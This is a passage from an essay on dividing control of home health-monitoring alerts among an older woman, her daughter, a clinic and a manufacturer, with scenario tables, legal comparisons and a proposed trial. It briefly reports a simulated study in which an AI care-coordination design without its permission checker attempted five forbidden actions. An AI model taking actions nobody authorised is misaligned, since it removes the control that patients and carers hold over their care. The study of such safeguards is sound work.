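Suppose that each of the five parties in turn had the last word on everything. (English law wouldn't give Nia that position while her mother can decide for herself.)

In January, after two falls from which she got up unaided, Mrs Pryce asks the service not to call an ambulance for minor falls. If the decision were hers, the service would ring Nia instead whenever Mrs Pryce answered and declined help, since a competent adult may refuse an ambulance. Nia would agree, but would want an ambulance if her mother was still on the floor after 15 minutes. The clinic would make an exception for any blow to the head because of the blood thinner. The manufacturer would refuse because it has never tested whether its software can distinguish minor falls from serious ones. A minimum rule about unanswered checks would allow the request, because she would have answered.

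In March, the clinic wants to stop alerts for Mrs Pryce's atrial fibrillation. She would agree once a nurse explained that they no longer change her treatment. Nia would refuse, because she can't see how knowing less could help a woman with heart failure. Her worry is reasonable, since a racing heart can make heart failure worse. The clinic would keep the alerts for fast episodes. The manufacturer would remove only false alerts, and most of Mrs Pryce's are real. A minimum rule would protect alerts for life-threatening rhythms and leave decisions about the rest to others.

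In May, Nia asks for a copy of every alert from every device. Mrs Pryce would share only the fall alerts, which she could want even if she had nothing to hide. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who was sent daily AI-written summaries of his 81-year-old mother's sensor data for three months. She had been willing to share everything, but a summary could be accurate in every sentence and still make her look inactive and housebound, when she wanted it to mention walking her dog. Nia would grant her own request. The clinic would rather not send Nia heart readings that it would then have to explain. The manufacturer would send copies to anyone the account holder listed, and Nia is the account holder. A minimum rule doesn't apply here, because it only requires an alert to reach someone able to help.

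In September, a software update raises the radar's alert threshold from the loose to the strict one in the invented example of 1,000 homes. Mrs Pryce would have a false alarm every 250 days instead of every 25, but the radar would miss more falls. She would accept the update because the false alarms wake her. Nia would refuse it. The clinic would keep the old threshold for anyone on a blood thinner. The monitoring service, which pays staff to answer the calls, would welcome the update. The manufacturer would install it everywhere because it thinks the change benefits its customers as a whole. A minimum rule would allow the update if the new threshold stayed below a legal cap. A rule that covered only unanswered checks would do nothing, because the system doesn't check on someone after a fall it no longer recognises.

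At 4 a.m. one November night, Mrs Pryce falls in the bathroom and doesn't answer the voice assistant. The app still has her January request, but only as "no ambulance after falls". Supporters of her right to decide would send help, because she never refused it for a fall that left her unable to speak. Nia and the clinic would send help too, and a minimum rule would require it. The manufacturer's system might not, depending on its design. The robot dog built by Meng and colleagues accepts four spoken commands ("help", "okay", "stop" and "reset"), none of which records a refusal in advance, so continued silence always leads to an alarm. An app with a single "no ambulance" box might only text Nia, who is asleep.

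| Event | Mrs Pryce | Nia | Clinic and monitoring service | Manufacturer | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants no ambulance after minor falls | Yes, if she answers | Yes, for 15 minutes | Yes, except after a blow to the head | No | Allows it |
| Clinic wants fewer rhythm alerts | Yes, once someone explains | No | Yes, except for fast episodes | Removes false alerts only | Allows it, except for life-threatening rhythms |
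| Nia wants every alert | Falls only | Yes | Falls only | Yes, as she holds the account | Doesn't apply |
| Update raises the threshold | Accepts | Refuses | Clinic refuses, service accepts | Installs it | Allows it below a cap |
| Silent fall with a refusal on file | Sends help, unless she refused it for silence | Sends help | Sends help | Depends on the design | Sends help |

The best reason to divide the powers is to make the other parties ask Mrs Pryce, not to let them outvote her. Her choices are sensible in every row, which is a good argument for leaving the decisions to her. But in March and September nobody has to ask her, and in November the app has lost the condition she attached to her refusal. As her memory gets worse, Nia will be the first to judge when Nia's own authority begins, and could then use it to approve her own request for every alert.

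### Who may change what

In the divided arrangement, one named person approves each change, and the others can object only on specified grounds.

| Change | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who can block it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ambulance if she answers and declines | Mrs Pryce | Mrs Pryce, after a talk with a nurse | Nobody, while she has capacity | Monitoring service and Nia |
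| Fewer rhythm alerts | Clinic | A named clinician | Mrs Pryce, until a second clinician has looked at it | Nia, if her mother agrees |
| Copies of alerts to Nia | Nia | Mrs Pryce | Mrs Pryce, at any time | Monitoring service |
| An update that withholds more | Manufacturer | Mrs Pryce | Monitoring service, for up to 30 days | Nia and the clinic |
| No alert even if she is silent | Mrs Pryce only | Mrs Pryce and a clinician from outside the household | That clinician, if she doesn't understand it or is under pressure | Monitoring service and Nia |

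If Mrs Pryce loses capacity for one of these decisions, Nia takes her place, with two exceptions. Nia can't approve her own request for copies, so a nurse at the clinic would decide that. Nobody can approve the last change on her mother's behalf.

Mrs Pryce's veto over the clinic is weaker than her veto over Nia, because she can't make a nurse keep reading alerts that the nurse thinks are useless. But she can get a second opinion and a list of what the clinic has stopped reading.

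If she doesn't reply to a proposal to withhold more alerts, nothing changes. The study by Li and colleagues shows the risk of treating silence as consent. Each day the mother had about an hour to remove sentences before the summary went to her son, and if she did nothing, it was sent. The veto was easy to live with, and she used it on only three of 90 days, removing ten sentences. But for part of the study the notices went to her spam folder, and she logged in on only about four days in five. On the days she missed, her son would have received a summary she had never seen. That is tolerable for a summary, but not for an update that makes the system miss more falls.

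Small, reversible changes don't need any of this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to undo, and tighter, time-limited access for others. A visiting care worker could therefore pause the bathroom radar for half an hour while helping Mrs Pryce wash, and it would restart by itself. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study with professional caregivers, also recommends agreed controls for switching off sensing.

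Some events always trigger an alert:

- A probable fall followed by silence goes to the monitoring service, which finds someone able to come and calls an ambulance if nobody accepts within a few minutes. Mrs Pryce could opt out only through the last row of the table.
- A request for help to the voice assistant goes to the same service. The household would have to pay for this connection if the assistant doesn't include it.
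- A heart rhythm that the clinic has listed as life-threatening goes to the service at any hour, not to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday.

Ending an alert should also be harder than starting one. The robot dog leaves emergency mode only after two "reset" commands within ten seconds, and "stop" halts its movement without cancelling the alert. For Mrs Pryce, the operator would ask a couple of specific questions before accepting that she was fine.

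### When permissions end and people disagree

Every permission to withhold alerts ends at a yearly review. Mrs Pryce can withdraw it sooner, and a hospital stay, a new diagnosis or a new medicine brings the review forward. The monitoring service phones a month before the review, and if nobody renews the permission, the system goes back to sending the alert.

An expired permission does little harm if Mrs Pryce can answer, because she can tell the operator again that she doesn't want an ambulance. Expiry matters much more if she has refused help even if she doesn't answer, since an ambulance could then come against her settled wishes. The clinician who approved that refusal would have to see her before it ran out. Shorter permissions wouldn't necessarily be safer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests for approval cause fatigue and lead people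 to grant broad, lasting permissions, while infrequent ones leave outdated authority in place.

During a disagreement, responders keep getting the alerts they already get, and relatives don't get any new ones. If the parties can't settle it within 14 days, someone not employed by the clinic or the manufacturer determines whether Mrs Pryce can make this decision. If she can, her choice stands; otherwise, Nia decides in her mother's best interests. The clinic can challenge Nia's decision, as a last resort in the Court of Protection.

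An outsider may also find it easier to be firm. One participant in the storyboard study by Chang and colleagues had a 92-year-old mother-in-law who had knocked off about four side mirrors and wouldn't stop driving. A mechanic, rather than her children, made her stop by telling her he could no longer pass her car at inspection.

The AI system doesn't settle any of these disputes. In *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026), patients and clinicians are expected to keep the final say, but the paper doesn't specify what an AI system should do when its suggestions conflict with those of a clinician or caregiver. In this household, the system would keep the existing setting and notify everyone involved of the disagreement.

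### Where these rules come from

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) is the closest published proposal. In its design, an AI model suggests actions, and separate software with fixed rules checks whether anyone has authorised them. A named person must approve sharing a summary or starting a professional review, and the approval records that person's role, what it covers and when it expires. The care service sets emergency procedures in advance, and the model can't downgrade them. If the person receiving care withdraws consent to contact a relative, the system stops contacting that relative. Relatives don't gain authority by being available. A change of model or policy suspends the automation until it passes its tests again.

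Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 simulated cases, and it handled all of them correctly. Two simpler systems handled only two cases and one case correctly. Without the component that checks permissions, the design handled 13 correctly and attempted five forbidden actions. The researchers wrote both the design and the cases, and no patients took part, so the result shows that the rules work together as intended but not that they would help anyone.

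American law already divides authority over a person's care plan. Under eCFR's *Home and Community-Based Services*, which sets conditions for some state Medicaid programmes, the person leads the planning, with a representative if necessary. Normally, a company that provides the person's care may not write the plan. Everyone responsible for carrying out the plan must sign it. The state must ensure a review at least every 12 months, and the planning process must include ways to resolve disagreements. In housing that a provider owns or controls, restricting a resident's privacy or visitors requires an assessed need, evidence that gentler methods failed, a time limit and the resident's consent.

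Norway gives relatives less power than this household does. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 62* (2013), an act of the Norwegian parliament, lets the care service decide whether to use alert and location technology for an adult who can't consent, provided it is necessary to prevent harm and in the person's interest. Staff ask the closest relatives, where possible, what the person would have wanted, but the relatives don't decide. The provision doesn't apply if the person objects. Helsedirektoratet's *Varslings- og lokaliseringsteknologi for personer med utviklingshemming* (2025), a letter from the country's health directorate, explains that people with intellectual disabilities have been under the same rules since September 2025. They can now consent for themselves if they have capacity, and nobody may override a capable person's objection. If someone without capacity objects, staff need a decision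 under stricter rules on coercion, and that decision lasts at most 12 months.

The hospital rule on who may set, change and switch off alarms separates the same powers, but within one organisation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines forms of delegation that access-control software could enforce, including permissions that expire and permissions that take effect only if several people approve.

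The yearly review, the named approver and the ban on approving one's own request therefore closely resemble rules used elsewhere. Four other rules are specific to this example, and nobody has tested them in a home. Silence counts as a refusal to withhold more alerts, the monitoring service holds updates for 30 days, the defaults for responders and relatives differ during a dispute, and a refusal that covers silence needs a second signature.

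### Objections to dividing the powers

If a nurse, a daughter, a company and Mrs Pryce herself all have a part in the settings, each may assume that another has checked them. Naming one approver for each change helps, and so does a rule from Medda and Gong's design that a task passes to someone else only when that person accepts it. An unanswered request stays open, with an owner and a deadline. These rules show who should have acted, but they may not settle who pays. A manufacturer's lawyer could still argue that everyone else who approved the settings shares the blame, and in many American states that could reduce what the company owes.

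The parties make these decisions in advance, so delay is a smaller problem than it may seem. Waiting two weeks to approve the September update would mean about half an extra false alarm for Mrs Pryce on average, and a 30-day hold would mean about one. The clinic can also switch a rhythm alert back on at once. But if an update both fixed a fault and raised the threshold, delaying it could be dangerous, so the manufacturer would have to release the two changes separately.

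Deadlock is more serious. The defaults favour alerts, so anyone who wants more of them can get their way temporarily by refusing to agree. Nia could question her mother's capacity every time they disagreed. To limit this, she would have to give a reason specific to that decision, and one assessment would settle the question until the next review unless Mrs Pryce's condition clearly changed. A determined daughter could still wear her mother down over the phone, which no table of vetoes would prevent.

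The strongest objection is probably that the arrangement is too complicated for Mrs Pryce, whose memory is failing. Renewing five permissions separately every three months would mean 20 renewals a year, so they all end on the same day. She wouldn't need to see the tables, only a page listing whom the system calls, when it won't call, and a number to ring if she changes her mind. The pilot of the decision aid Let's Talk Tech is encouraging, but nearly all the people with dementia in it took part with a spouse, and Mrs Pryce lives alone.

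Her health record is one place to keep the page. Berridge and colleagues showed 32 clinicians a report from Let's Talk Tech. Thirty said they would want such reports for their patients, and 25 wanted them in the health record. A monitoring service would also need access, since the clinic is closed at night.

If each household needed two hours of professional time a year, a million households would need two million hours, or about 1,250 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. That much time is hard to justify for a healthy 70-year-old with a watch, who could choose her own settings, subject to a minimum rule for silence. It is easier to justify for people who have several devices, a failing memory and a relative with legal authority, particularly if a care service already reviews their plan each year.

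### A trial of divided control

Researchers could compare divided with single control by randomly assigning households like this one to three groups. In the first, whoever set up the devices would control them, as now. The second would use the divided arrangement. In the third, one person would keep control, but the occupant and one other person would get a notice of every change. The third group is worth including because notices are easy to provide and might achieve most of the benefit of dividing control. All three groups would keep the alert after an unanswered check, since withdrawing it for an experiment would be hard to justify.

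The obvious outcome to measure is how often a real emergency fails to reach anyone able to help, but that would require a very large trial. Researchers would need about 680 emergencies in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% to 10%. At the rate of emergencies in the Berlin study of home alarms, that means roughly 4,500 people per group.

A smaller trial could measure whether the settings match what the occupant wants. An interviewer who didn't know which group the occupant was in would ask her whom the system should call in several situations, and a colleague would compare her answers with the actual settings. If 60% of homes matched under single control and 75% under divided control, about 150 households per group would be enough to detect the difference. With the occupants' agreement, the monitoring service could also run test alerts and time how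 long a person took to accept each one.

Medda and Gong suggest other measures for a pilot of their system, including safety incidents, false alerts per person per day, and the time that staff and unpaid carers spend. Researchers should also count the devices that people unplug and the disputes that last more than 14 days. They should follow households for at least two years, because the arrangement matters most when an occupant starts to lose capacity, and few would do so in the first six months.

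Divided control would be hard to defend if its settings matched people's wishes no better than the settings in the group with notices, or if more occupants unplugged their devices. If it did better only in homes where the occupant's memory was failing, services could reserve it for those homes.
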